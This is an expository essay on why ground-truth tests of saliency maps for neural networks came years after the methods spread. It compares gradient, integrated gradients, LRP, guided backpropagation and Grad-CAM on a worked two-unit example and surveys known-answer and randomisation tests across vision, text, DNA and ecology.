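# Why ground-truth evaluation of saliency methods arrived years after the methods spread

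## What a saliency map is and what would make one correct

A saliency map gives each feature of an input a score for how much that feature mattered to a model's output. For an image, the features are pixels, and people usually view the map as a heatmap over the picture. A saliency method, which many papers call a feature attribution method, computes such a map from a model and an input. Engineers and doctors use these maps to check, for instance, whether a network that grades eye scans relies on the lesions, or whether one that names animals relies on the animal or on the grass behind it. The methods spread through research on neural networks from 2013, but tests that could show a map to be wrong about the network became common only from about 2018. The right test depends on exactly what the scores are meant to measure.

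### The classifier and its gradient

An image classifier takes in an image as a long list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in each colour, and computes one score for every class on its list. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, write this as

$$class(x) = \operatorname{argmax}_{c}\, S_c(x)$$

where $x$ is the image and $S_c(x)$ the score of class $c$. Between image and score lie layers of simple units. A typical unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight that training has set, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. That last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU: $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. None of this arithmetic is secret. But a large network has millions of weights, and reading through them won't tell anyone which pixels made the score for "gazelle" high.

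The gradient is the oldest and simplest answer. Nudge one pixel by a tiny amount, leave the others alone, and divide the change in the score by the change in the pixel. Doing this for every pixel gives the gradient:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

In practice, backpropagation computes the whole list in a single pass, without nudging pixels one by one. It starts with a signal of 1 at the score and works back through the layers, multiplying by the weights on the way. At a ReLU, the signal passes only if the unit was on (its total was positive).

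In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explain why the gradient might measure a pixel's importance. They start from a model that is a weighted sum of pixels, where the size of a pixel's weight measures how important the pixel is. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but near any given image a weighted sum approximates it, with the gradient as the weights. They say they want to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on the class score, which is still a fair description of what a saliency map is supposed to show. To rank the pixels, they take the absolute value of the gradient and, in a colour image, keep the largest of each pixel's three values.

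### Six further methods

Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. A pixel whose value is zero therefore always scores zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black is zero, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background.

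Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compares the input with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, usually a black image. It follows the straight line from baseline to input and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

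The scores then sum exactly to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral with between 20 and 300 points on the line.

SmoothGrad deals with a different worry, that the gradient may jump about between images that look identical to the eye. It adds random noise to the image $n$ times and averages the resulting maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)\big)$$

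Some versions average the absolute values of the gradients instead. Sarpong and Commey (2026) show in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the signed average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, but the absolute average is not the gradient of any blurred model.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) sends the score itself back through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call the quantity that travels "relevance". The output starts with relevance equal to its score, and each unit $k$ divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each one fed into it:

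$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight from $i$ to $k$. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Positive relevance is evidence for the class, and negative relevance is evidence against it. Bach and colleagues define LRP by these conservation constraints, so more than one rule qualifies. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) reports that the basic rule above, without modifications for numerical stability, gives the same map as gradient times input up to a scaling factor.

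Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass at each ReLU. The signal $R^{l+1}$ gets through only if the unit was on in the forward pass and the signal itself is positive.

$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[f^{l} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;R^{l+1}$$

where $f^l$ is the unit's activation and each bracket counts as 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, add the second condition to keep out units that lower the activation they want to visualise. They are open that the result is not a true gradient.

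Grad-CAM stops short of the pixels. It works on a convolutional layer, normally the last one, whose units form coarse grids called feature maps; each grid $A^k$ records where in the image some pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient over each grid's $Z$ cells to get a weight for the grid, and then add up the weighted grids:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

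The final ReLU keeps only the locations that contribute positively to the class score. For VGG, a standard image network, the map has 14 × 14 cells, so it can show where a cat is but is too coarse to pick out its whiskers.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs and two units:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)$$

Suppose $x_1$ is the brightness of a patch on an animal and $x_2$ the brightness of a patch of grass behind it. The network scores how much the animal stands out. At $x = (2, 1)$ the output is $2 - 1 = 1$.

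Both units are on. Raising $x_1$ a little raises the output by the same amount, and raising $x_2$ a little lowers it by the same amount, so the gradient is $(1, -1)$. Multiplying by the input gives $(2, -1)$. Integrated gradients from a baseline of $(0, 0)$ follows the line $(2\alpha, \alpha)$ to the input. Both units are on everywhere along this line except at its start, so the two integrals are 1 and −1, and multiplying them by the input gives $(2, -1)$ again. This map sums to 1, as completeness requires. LRP starts with a relevance of 1 at the output and divides it in proportion to the units' contributions of 2 and −1, which also gives $(2, -1)$. SmoothGrad returns the plain gradient as long as the noise is small. With a standard deviation of 1, some noisy copies push an input below zero and switch its unit off, and the average is about $(0.98, -0.84)$. Grad-CAM does not apply because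 the network has no grid of cells.

Guided backpropagation sends a signal of 1 back from the output. The signal reaches the first unit as $+1$ and passes through. It reaches the second as $-1$, because of the minus sign in $f$, so the extra condition blocks it.

| Method | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient, sign dropped | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, small noise | 1 | −1 |
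| Gradient times input | 2 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 2 | −1 |
| LRP, basic rule | 2 | −1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 0 |

If the map is read as showing what the output depends on, it is wrong. The last row implies that $x_2$ does not matter, but setting $x_2$ to 0 changes the output from 1 to 2.

Sundararajan and colleagues turn this kind of check into a rule. If an input and a baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. Guided backpropagation breaks this rule on the points $(2, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$. The counterexample Sundararajan and colleagues give is nearly the same network with one more ReLU around it.

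Guided backpropagation misses some inputs that raise the score, so it fails even as a method for showing only evidence in favour, which would exclude the brightness of the grass because that counts against. For example, at $x = 0.5$, $g(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises exactly as fast as $x$ does, because the two minus signs cancel. Guided backpropagation gives $x$ a score of zero because it blocks the signal after the first minus sign, before the second can turn it positive. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the same failure in a two-input version of this network.

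There is a further oddity. Replace $f$ by $\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 100\,\text{ReLU}(x_2)$, a network that the grass dominates completely, or by $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ alone, which ignores the grass. Guided backpropagation gives $(1, 0)$ for all three. The map is correct for the last of them, but only because it would have been the same anyway. (In full-size image classifiers, too, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found guided backpropagation maps that barely respond to the weights.)

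### Looking right and being right

Plausibility is how reasonable a map looks to a person. To someone who has never seen the formula for $f$, the wrong map, $(1, 0)$, probably looks more reasonable than $(2, -1)$. It puts all its weight on the animal, which is where a sensible person would look, while $(2, -1)$ puts some on the grass and may look noisy. One form of plausibility is what Smilkov and colleagues call visual coherence, meaning that the highlights fall on the object of interest and not on the background.

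Faithfulness is how accurately a map shows what the model relied on. Selvaraju and colleagues define it similarly, as a visualisation's ability to "accurately explain the function learned by the model". A map can have either of the two properties without the other. If a network uses the grass, a faithful map has to show the grass, even if that looks silly.

Measuring faithfulness directly requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which features the model relies on, to score the map against. For $f$, the formula provides this knowledge. In computer vision, however, "ground truth" usually refers to labels and outlines that people have added to images. An outline around a gazelle shows where the gazelle is, but not whether the network relied on the gazelle.

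A known-answer test scores a saliency method on a model that relies on known features. The two-unit example is a very small test of this kind. We know from the network's definition that the output depends on both inputs, so we can compute the map and check whether it agrees. Passing means little, since a method can get two units right and still fail on a million. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) argues that an explanation method should work reliably on the simplest networks. Failing is therefore more informative than passing, because there is little reason to trust a method on a network too complex to check if it gets a simple one wrong.

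### Three questions that a map might answer

In the table, the gradient and gradient times input give $x_1$ different scores, and both are correct because they measure different things. Kindermans and colleagues sort explanation methods by whether they show the function (what the model is sensitive to), the attribution (what contributed to this output) or the signal (what in the data predicts the label).

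Sensitivity is how much the output responds to small changes from the current input, and the gradient measures it exactly. But the gradient can be a poor guide to contribution. At $x = 2$, the earlier function $g(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ has levelled off at 1, so the gradient is 0 and a small change in $x$ would not affect the output. Yet raising $x$ from 0 to 2 takes the output from 0 to 1, so integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives $x$ a score of 1.

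A feature's contribution is always measured against some reference. With the baseline at $(0, 1)$ instead of $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients on the two-unit network returns $(2, 0)$. The zero is legitimate because $x_2$ is the same in the input and the baseline, so it explains none of the difference between them. Guided backpropagation has no baseline, so its zeros can't be justified this way. When features interact, even a fixed baseline may not settle how to split the credit. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients assigns all the credit to $x_1$, while another rule, which averages over the orders in which the features could be switched on, gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer "seems somewhat subjective". Complete knowledge of a model can therefore show that a map leaves out something the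 model uses, but it may not determine every number on a correct map.

Which inputs predict the label depends on the data, so it cannot be determined from the network alone. Suppose the label is $y$ and the scene's lighting is $\varepsilon$, which varies independently of $y$ and is always strong enough to keep both inputs positive. In one data set, $x_1 = y + \varepsilon$ and $x_2 = \varepsilon$, so only the animal patch carries information about the label. In another, $x_1 = \varepsilon$ and $x_2 = \varepsilon - y$, so only the grass does. The network $f$ subtracts $x_2$ from $x_1$, which recovers the label exactly in both. At $(2, 1)$ the label is 1 in either case, and every method in the table returns the same map for both data sets.

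## How long the delay was, and where there was none

Anyone could have done the check on the two-unit network in 2013, since it takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Researchers tested saliency maps in some way from the first papers on, but the benchmarks that score gradient-based maps of photographs against planted signals date from 2019 and later. Ecologists had already scored explanations of neural networks against known answers in 2004, before anyone had made a saliency map of a deep image network, and researchers working on text and DNA were doing the same by 2016 and 2017.

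### What the first papers offered as evidence

Zeiler and Fergus posted *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, which presents the deconvolution method, in November 2013. The method sends a feature map's activity back to the pixels, letting only positive signals through at each ReLU. (Guided backpropagation later combined this rule with the ordinary gradient's.) Most of their evidence is pictures, but in one small experiment they slid a grey square across three photographs and recorded the activity of one feature map and the probability of the correct class. The activity fell when the square covered the part that their method had picked out, and they took this to validate their other pictures.

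That is a real test, because the result could have contradicted them, but it is very small. It also shows that a picture of one feature map reveals little about the classifier's answer. In a photograph of a car, the feature map responded most strongly to the lettering, while the class probability depended most on the wheel.

A month later Simonyan and colleagues posted the gradient method, with maps for randomly selected test images and a result from a public contest in locating objects. To produce their entry, they took the top 5% of pixels in each map and used an algorithm that segments images by colour to grow them into a region. They then drew a box around the region. The error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on object locations, and 50.0% for their fully supervised entry of the year before. This is impressive for a network that had never been trained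 to locate objects. But the score measures how well the method locates the object, and it depends partly on the segmentation algorithm.

Guided backpropagation followed in December 2014. Springenberg and colleagues supported it only with side-by-side pictures, describing its results as "sharper" and "cleaner" than those of deconvolution, although the same paper reports the network's classification errors to a hundredth of a percentage point.

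The July 2015 paper on layer-wise relevance propagation contains heatmaps of drawn shapes, handwritten digits and photographs, and also an early deletion test. For Grad-CAM, in October 2016, Selvaraju and colleagues ran studies with people and found that the maps helped untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one. The November 2016 preprint on integrated gradients justified the method mainly by axioms. The SmoothGrad paper of June 2017 again relied on side-by-side pictures. As late as March 2018, the survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* listed as a major limitation of such visualisations that interpreting them typically depended on the inventors' own visual inspection.

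### Counting the months

The length of the delay depends on what counts as a test. There was no delay if a test using three photographs and a grey square counts. There was also none if localisation tests count, because they appeared together with the gradient method.

Deletion tests took somewhat longer. They remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how far the model's output falls. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) extended the LRP paper's deletion test from two-valued images to colour photographs. They write that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet asked how to evaluate heatmaps objectively. But all five had also worked on the LRP paper, which introduced the test two months earlier. They compared the gradient, deconvolution and LRP on three large collections of photographs, and LRP performed best.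 They did not test guided backpropagation, which was then nine months old.

Several kinds of test came later. In October 2016 Mahendran and Vedaldi compared a method's maps for different units of the same network, and Adebayo and colleagues credit them with showing that some methods hardly distinguish between units. The input-shift test of November 2017 adds a constant to every image, corrects the network's first layer to keep its output the same, and checks whether the map also stays the same. Remove-and-retrain (ROAR), from June 2018, is a deletion test that trains a new network on the altered images. Randomisation tests, from October 2018, replace the network's weights or its training labels with random ones. Planted-signal benchmarks appeared from July 2019 through 2021.

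The table gives the gaps in months for three of the methods.

| Test | Date | Months after the gradient (Dec 2013) | After guided backpropagation (Dec 2014) | After integrated gradients (Nov 2016) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion, two-valued images | Jul 2015 | 19 | 7 | test came first |
| Deletion, photographs | Sep 2015 | 21 | 9 | test came first |
| Comparing units | Oct 2016 | 34 | 22 | test came first |
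| Input shift | Nov 2017 | 47 | 35 | 12 |
| Remove and retrain | Jun 2018 | 54 | 42 | 19 |
| Randomisation | Oct 2018 | 58 | 46 | 23 |
| Planted signals, photographs | Jul 2019 | 67 | 55 | 32 |

These delays run until a kind of test became available, which may be well before anyone ran it on a given method. They are shorter for newer methods because those methods appeared closer to the tests. Planted signals in photographs, for example, came only 25 months after SmoothGrad. For the same method, the delay can be 19 months or 67, depending on the test, and the tests with the shortest delays have the results that are hardest to interpret. The delay probably did the most harm with guided backpropagation, which had been in use for almost four years when the randomisation tests showed that its maps barely respond to the weights.

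The starting date is debatable as well. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, had already proposed the gradient of a classifier's predicted probability as an explanation, for classifiers other than deep networks, and Simonyan and colleagues cite them for a similar technique. Part of their evidence was a toy problem with a known answer. One class filled a triangle in a plane, so readers could see which of the two coordinates ought to matter near each edge and compare that with the plotted arrows. They also explained a classifier that predicts whether a chemical damages DNA, and found that the explanations agreed with what chemists know about toxic groups of atoms. That knowledge is about chemicals, though, and the classifier might have used something else. If the count starts in December 2009, randomisation tests took 106 months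 to appear and tests with signals planted in photographs took 115.

### Tests with a known answer outside photographs

Ecologists use neural networks to predict an outcome from a table of measurements, and they want to know which variables matter. In 2003 the journal *Ecological Modelling* published a comparison of eight methods for measuring each variable's importance, using a real data set. In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) objected that nobody knows the true importance of the variables in real data, so the comparison could not show which method was accurate. They simulated data with relationships they had set themselves, and compared each method's ranking of the variables with the true ranking.

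The best method used the connection weights. It multiplies the weights along each path from a variable through a hidden unit to the output, and adds up the products:

$$I_i = \sum_h w_{ih}\, v_h$$

where $w_{ih}$ is the weight from variable $i$ to hidden unit $h$ and $v_h$ the weight from there to the output. If the hidden units were linear, this would be exactly the gradient. Its average similarity to the true ranking was 0.92, while the other methods reached between 0.28 and 0.74. It was also the only one that consistently put all the variables in the right order. The worst was Garson's algorithm, which works with the absolute sizes of the weights and ignores their signs. It was also the method that ecologists used most.

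Olden and colleagues knew the relationship in their simulated data, but not exactly what the networks had learned from it. A network might learn a somewhat different relationship, and a method that faithfully reported it would then score lower. With simple relationships and accurate networks, this is probably a minor problem, and it could hardly explain a spread from 0.28 to 0.92.

The sparse-classifier test in *Why Should I Trust You?* (February 2016) doesn't have this problem, because the model itself is known. The paper introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction of any classifier. For a text, LIME repeatedly deletes random words, records the classifier's output for each altered version, and fits a weighted sum of the words to these outputs, counting versions close to the original more heavily. The words with the largest weights are the explanation.

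To find out whether such explanations are faithful, the paper used classifiers that anyone can read. One was a decision tree and the other a sparse logistic regression, which is a weighted sum of a few words turned into a probability. Both judged whether reviews of books or DVDs were positive, and the training made sure that neither used more than 10 words for any review. If $G$ is the set of words that the classifier used and $E$ the set of up to 10 words in the explanation, the score is the share of the used words that the explanation recovers:

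$$\text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap G|}{|G|}$$

LIME recovered more than 90% of the words the classifier used, on average, for both classifiers and both kinds of review. A greedy method, which keeps removing the word that contributes most until the prediction flips, did much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often changes nothing. One flaw is that wrong words don't lower the score. If the classifier used four words, an explanation with those four and six irrelevant ones still gets a perfect score.

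The comparison also included the gradient method of Baehrens and colleagues, which had low recall. This was the first poor result for a gradient explanation in the tests described here, but it is weak evidence about gradients in general. When a classifier gives no smooth probability, Baehrens and colleagues fit a smooth stand-in to it and take the gradient of the stand-in. The LIME paper attributes the low recall to the stand-in, which is hard to fit when there are thousands of possible words.

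In another experiment, *Why Should I Trust You?* planted 10 artificial features in the data. Each appeared in 10% of the training examples of one class and 20% of the other, but equally often in both classes of the test data. A classifier that relied on them would do well in validation and fail later. The experiment used pairs of classifiers whose validation accuracy was almost the same but whose test accuracy differed by at least five percentage points. A simulated user distrusted any artificial features that appeared in an explanation and had to pick the better classifier of each pair. LIME's explanations led to the right choice more often than the greedy method's, and explanations from the gradient stand-in were only slightly better than random ones.

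Genomics provided a test of the methods that vision researchers were using. Proteins that regulate genes bind to short DNA patterns called motifs, and biologists train networks on DNA partly to discover new ones. *Not Just a Black Box*, first posted in May 2016, introduced DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activity with its activity on a neutral reference input and passes the differences back to the input. The paper tried it on artificial sequences of 200 letters. Positive sequences contained both GATA and CAGATG, and negative ones contained only one of the two, once or twice, so a network had to use both to do well. The paper did not score the methods, but in the example it shows, DeepLIFT highlights both patterns and gradient times input misses GATA.

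By April 2017 Shrikumar and colleagues had expanded this into a fuller test. They drew the background letters at random and inserted up to three copies of the motifs of two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1, and a quarter neither. One network learned three tasks: detecting GATA1, detecting TAL1, and detecting whether both were present. For each sequence, Shrikumar and colleagues found the five stretches of DNA that best matched a motif and added up the importance each method assigned to them. A TAL1 motif ought to score high on the TAL1 and joint tasks and low on the GATA1 task.

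Guided backpropagation, multiplied by the input because that worked better on DNA, gave positive importance to TAL1 motifs on the GATA1 task. This is hard to justify, because with four equal groups of sequences, the presence of TAL1 carries no information about the presence of GATA1, so the network had no obvious reason to use it. Both guided backpropagation and gradient times input also gave too much importance to weak, accidental matches. On the joint task, gradient times input, integrated gradients and one version of DeepLIFT sometimes gave a strong TAL1 motif total importance of zero or less.

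The joint-task result is weaker evidence against integrated gradients than it seems. A unit that detects whether two things are both present can behave much like $\min(x_1, x_2)$, and for that function integrated gradients gives one input all the credit. Shrikumar and colleagues count this as a miss, as would a biologist looking for motifs. They also adjusted their own method, DeepLIFT, to the task. The version that did best on handwritten digits was noisy on DNA, so they used a mixture of two rules instead.

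For text, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, made test documents in which they knew where the evidence should lie. They trained five types of network to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics, and the same five types to sort Yelp reviews into positive and negative. Then they split the test documents into sentences, shuffled the sentences, and joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents. If a network assigns a hybrid to electronics, the evidence should lie in the sentences that come from electronics posts. A method gets a hit when its highest-scoring word falls in such a sentence. The table shows the lowest and highest share of hits across the five types of network.

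| Method | Yelp reviews | Newsgroup posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random word | 0.66–0.70 | 0.19–0.22 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.61–0.70 | 0.25–0.79 |
| Gradient times input | 0.77–0.88 | 0.59–0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.84–0.90 | 0.60–0.89 |
| LRP | 0.84–0.92 | 0.79–0.89 |
| LIMSSE | 0.91–0.94 | 0.83–0.89 |

(LIMSSE is Poerner and colleagues' variant of LIME, which samples short runs of words instead of deleting words one by one.) A random word does well on Yelp because there are only two classes, so most sentences in a hybrid come from reviews of the class the network predicts. On these reviews, the size of the gradient, the closest relative of the map Simonyan and colleagues proposed, did no better than the random word. It beat the random word on the newsgroup posts, though only barely for one of the five networks. Poerner and colleagues suspect that it performs poorly because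 it doesn't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. The two-unit network has the same problem, because the animal and the grass get the same score once the sign is removed.

They acknowledge that a positive review can contain a negative sentence and will almost certainly contain neutral ones, so they trust the comparison between methods more than the absolute numbers.

Their other test used grammar. A network reads the start of a sentence and predicts whether the coming verb is singular or plural, so the subject should be the most important word. The order of the methods changed on this test. When the prediction was right, LRP put the subject first in 86 to 91% of cases and LIMSSE in 62 to 67%, about the same as a rule that always picks the word just before the verb. LIMSSE did worse because it looks at runs of at most six words, and the subject can be much further from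 the verb. A method can therefore do well on one known-answer test and poorly on another, depending on the kind of evidence the test contains.

### Near misses with images

Image researchers came close to such tests more than once. In 2015, Bach and colleagues trained a classifier on drawings of polygons and circles. A drawing was a positive example if it contained at least one polygon, so the correct map was clear in advance. In the example they show, the map is positive around polygons, weakly negative around circles, and near zero on the empty background. They describe the result as plausible but don't score it or compare it with another method's. The classifier was also an older type that counts local visual patterns, not a neural network.

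*Why Should I Trust You?* came closer still, with a signal planted in real photographs 41 months before the benchmarks of 2019. It describes a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, deliberately chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier used features from one layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance.

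The experiment, however, measured how the explanations changed people's judgments. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with LIME's. Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. To turn this into a test of saliency methods, someone would have had to spend perhaps a few days computing maps by several methods on the same photographs and measuring how much of each map lay on the snow.

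People could therefore run known-answer tests, and did, even on the gradient methods. Shrikumar and colleagues scored those methods on DNA 40 months after Simonyan and colleagues posted the gradient method, and Poerner and colleagues scored them on text after 49 months. The delay for photographs was 67 months.

### What the other fields had

One possible reason for the difference is that some readers cannot judge a map by eye. A map that highlights the dog in a photograph looks right to almost anyone, but a reader who doesn't know the motif can't tell whether a highlighted stretch in a string of 200 DNA letters is plausible. A ranking of ecological variables is similarly hard to judge without knowing the subject.

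Text doesn't fit this explanation. Two of the four early tests were on text, even though anyone can see that "terrible" is a sensible word to highlight in a bad review. Poerner and colleagues even had word lists in which people had marked the relevant words, and they give an example of why that was not enough. The surname Kolstad occurs 13 times in the newsgroup posts, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a network will probably learn it as a sign of electronics. LRP marked the name as relevant, but the human annotator did not. Poerner and colleagues could have relied on human judgement, but decided against it because they thought it measured the wrong thing.

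Ecology doesn't fit well either, because the delay there was longer than in image recognition even though there was no attractive picture to mislead anyone. Garson's algorithm dates from 1991 and became the most popular method. It remained so until Olden and colleagues found, 13 years after it was introduced, that it was the worst of those they compared.

A habit of simulation seems a better explanation. Olden and colleagues treat a comparison as flawed when the true answer is unknown, as a statistician would. Shrikumar and colleagues could take their motifs from published statistical models, so making a sequence with a known answer took almost no effort. Words and motifs are also separate units that a researcher can insert or count, and a classifier can be useful with only ten words, while ten pixels are too few for anyone to recognise a dog. Photographs with known answers take more effort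 to make, though the wolf and husky experiment shows that 20 of them could be enough.

Four papers are too few to decide between these explanations, especially since they were chosen because they ran the test. There may be many papers on ecology or DNA from the same years that explained a network without testing the explanation. The fields also differ in too many ways at once, including the size of the networks, the kind of data and what readers expect. In three of the four papers, the method that did best was one the paper introduced, which suggests another explanation: people build a known-answer test when they have a new method that they expect to pass it. To separate the causes, someone would have to count, for each field and year, how many of the papers that proposed or used an explanation method checked it against a known answer.

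## Judging maps by whether they look right

Much of the early evidence for saliency maps of photographs consisted of the maps themselves, printed next to the pictures. The argument behind such figures usually goes unstated, but it has to run roughly like this:

1. The map marks the object in the picture.
2. A good classifier uses the object to recognise it.
3. Therefore the map shows what the classifier used.

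Anyone can see whether a map marks the animal in a photo. The classifier often does use the animal, though the one in the wolf and husky experiment used the snow. But even when the map marks the animal and the classifier uses it, it doesn't follow that the map reflects what the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier uses the gazelle in a photo, and a map marks the gazelle only because it has sharp outlines. The map then agrees with the classifier by coincidence, and it will still mark the gazelle if someone swaps in a classifier that uses the grass.

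How much a good-looking map should count depends on how often an unfaithful method would produce one. If $F$ means that the method is faithful and $L$ that its map marks the object, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(F \mid L)}{P(\text{not } F \mid L)} = \frac{P(L \mid F)}{P(L \mid \text{not } F)} \cdot \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not } F)}$$

If unfaithful methods mark the object about as often as faithful ones, the first ratio on the right is close to 1, and we learn almost nothing from the map about whether the method is faithful. This is a risk with photographs of a single large, centered object.

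### The edge detector

An edge detector marks the places in an image where brightness changes sharply, using no classifier or training data. Adebayo and colleagues put its output next to saliency maps of three photographs, computed for Google's Inception v3 network. The edge detector's marks looked strikingly similar to some of the maps, and they fell on parts of the picture that seem relevant to the class. The closest matches were the maps from guided backpropagation and its variants, including guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map to add detail. When Adebayo and colleagues blacked out everything in a picture except its edges, the maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM looked much the same.

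An edge detector passes the visual test even though it cannot explain any classifier. Its similarity to guided backpropagation doesn't prove that guided backpropagation only detects edges, since a network might rely on edges, and a faithful map would then show them. Testing this requires changing the network and checking whether the map changes too.

### Replacing the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in two ways. In the cascading version, they replaced the weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting at the output layer and working down until no trained weights remained. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, which was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. After each step they recomputed the map for the same image and compared it with the original map. In the other version, they randomised a single layer at a time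 and left the rest alone, to see which layers a map depends on. They repeated the tests on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST).

In the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of the digits and clothes, so that a 0 might carry the label 7, and trained networks until they got more than 95% of the training examples right. A network can only do this by memorising the examples, and these networks did no better than guessing on new images. Their maps should differ from those of a network that learned the true labels, because there is no longer any relation between image and label to explain.

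They compared maps using four measures. The first two were Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by score and correlates the ranks, computed with and without the signs of the scores. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of the two maps, and the fourth correlates the directions of their edges. To check the scale, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all four measures were very close to zero.

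The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps stayed almost the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. In the label test, guided backpropagation's maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. In a medical example, a network had learned to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with completely random weights, so a doctor could not have told from the second map that the network had learned nothing.

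Maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients looked less changed by randomisation than their signed rank correlations indicated. In the maps of a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several steps of randomisation. The rank correlation stayed high when signs were ignored, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

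Multiplying an image by its gradient can show a digit even if the network has learned nothing about digits. Suppose a row of four pixels has the values $(0, 0, 1, 1)$, with black background on the left and part of a digit on the right. Multiplying them by a random gradient such as $(0.4, -0.9, 0.6, -0.7)$ gives $(0, 0, 0.6, -0.7)$. Without the signs, this is $(0, 0, 0.6, 0.7)$, which shows the digit against the black background. Almost any other gradient would put the zeros in the same places.

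Earlier in 2018, a workshop paper by the same group (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*) had reported that random networks give maps similar to those of trained ones, both visually and numerically. Two of the inventors of integrated gradients disagreed. In their reply, *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) noted that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives all of these pixels a score of zero for any network, and the shared zeros raise the correlation between maps. Two lists have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half their entries are zero in the same places, even when the remaining entries are unrelated positive numbers.

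When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the pixels that weren't black, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was random, which is the same as multiplying one image by two random vectors and correlating the results. When they kept the signs, it dropped to zero. They conceded, however, that people look at the pictures rather than the numbers. So the scores from integrated gradients depend on the weights, but the picture people usually draw from them hardly does.

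### Why guided backpropagation copies the picture

Mahendran and Vedaldi came close to the same result in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, two years before the full randomisation paper. They treated the gradient, deconvolution and a hybrid of the two as one procedure that runs a network backwards from a chosen unit to the pixels. The hybrid follows the same rule at each ReLU as guided backpropagation. The procedure needs a choice of unit and a record of the forward pass, which lists the units that were on and, for each pooling layer, where the largest value was in each small neighbourhood.

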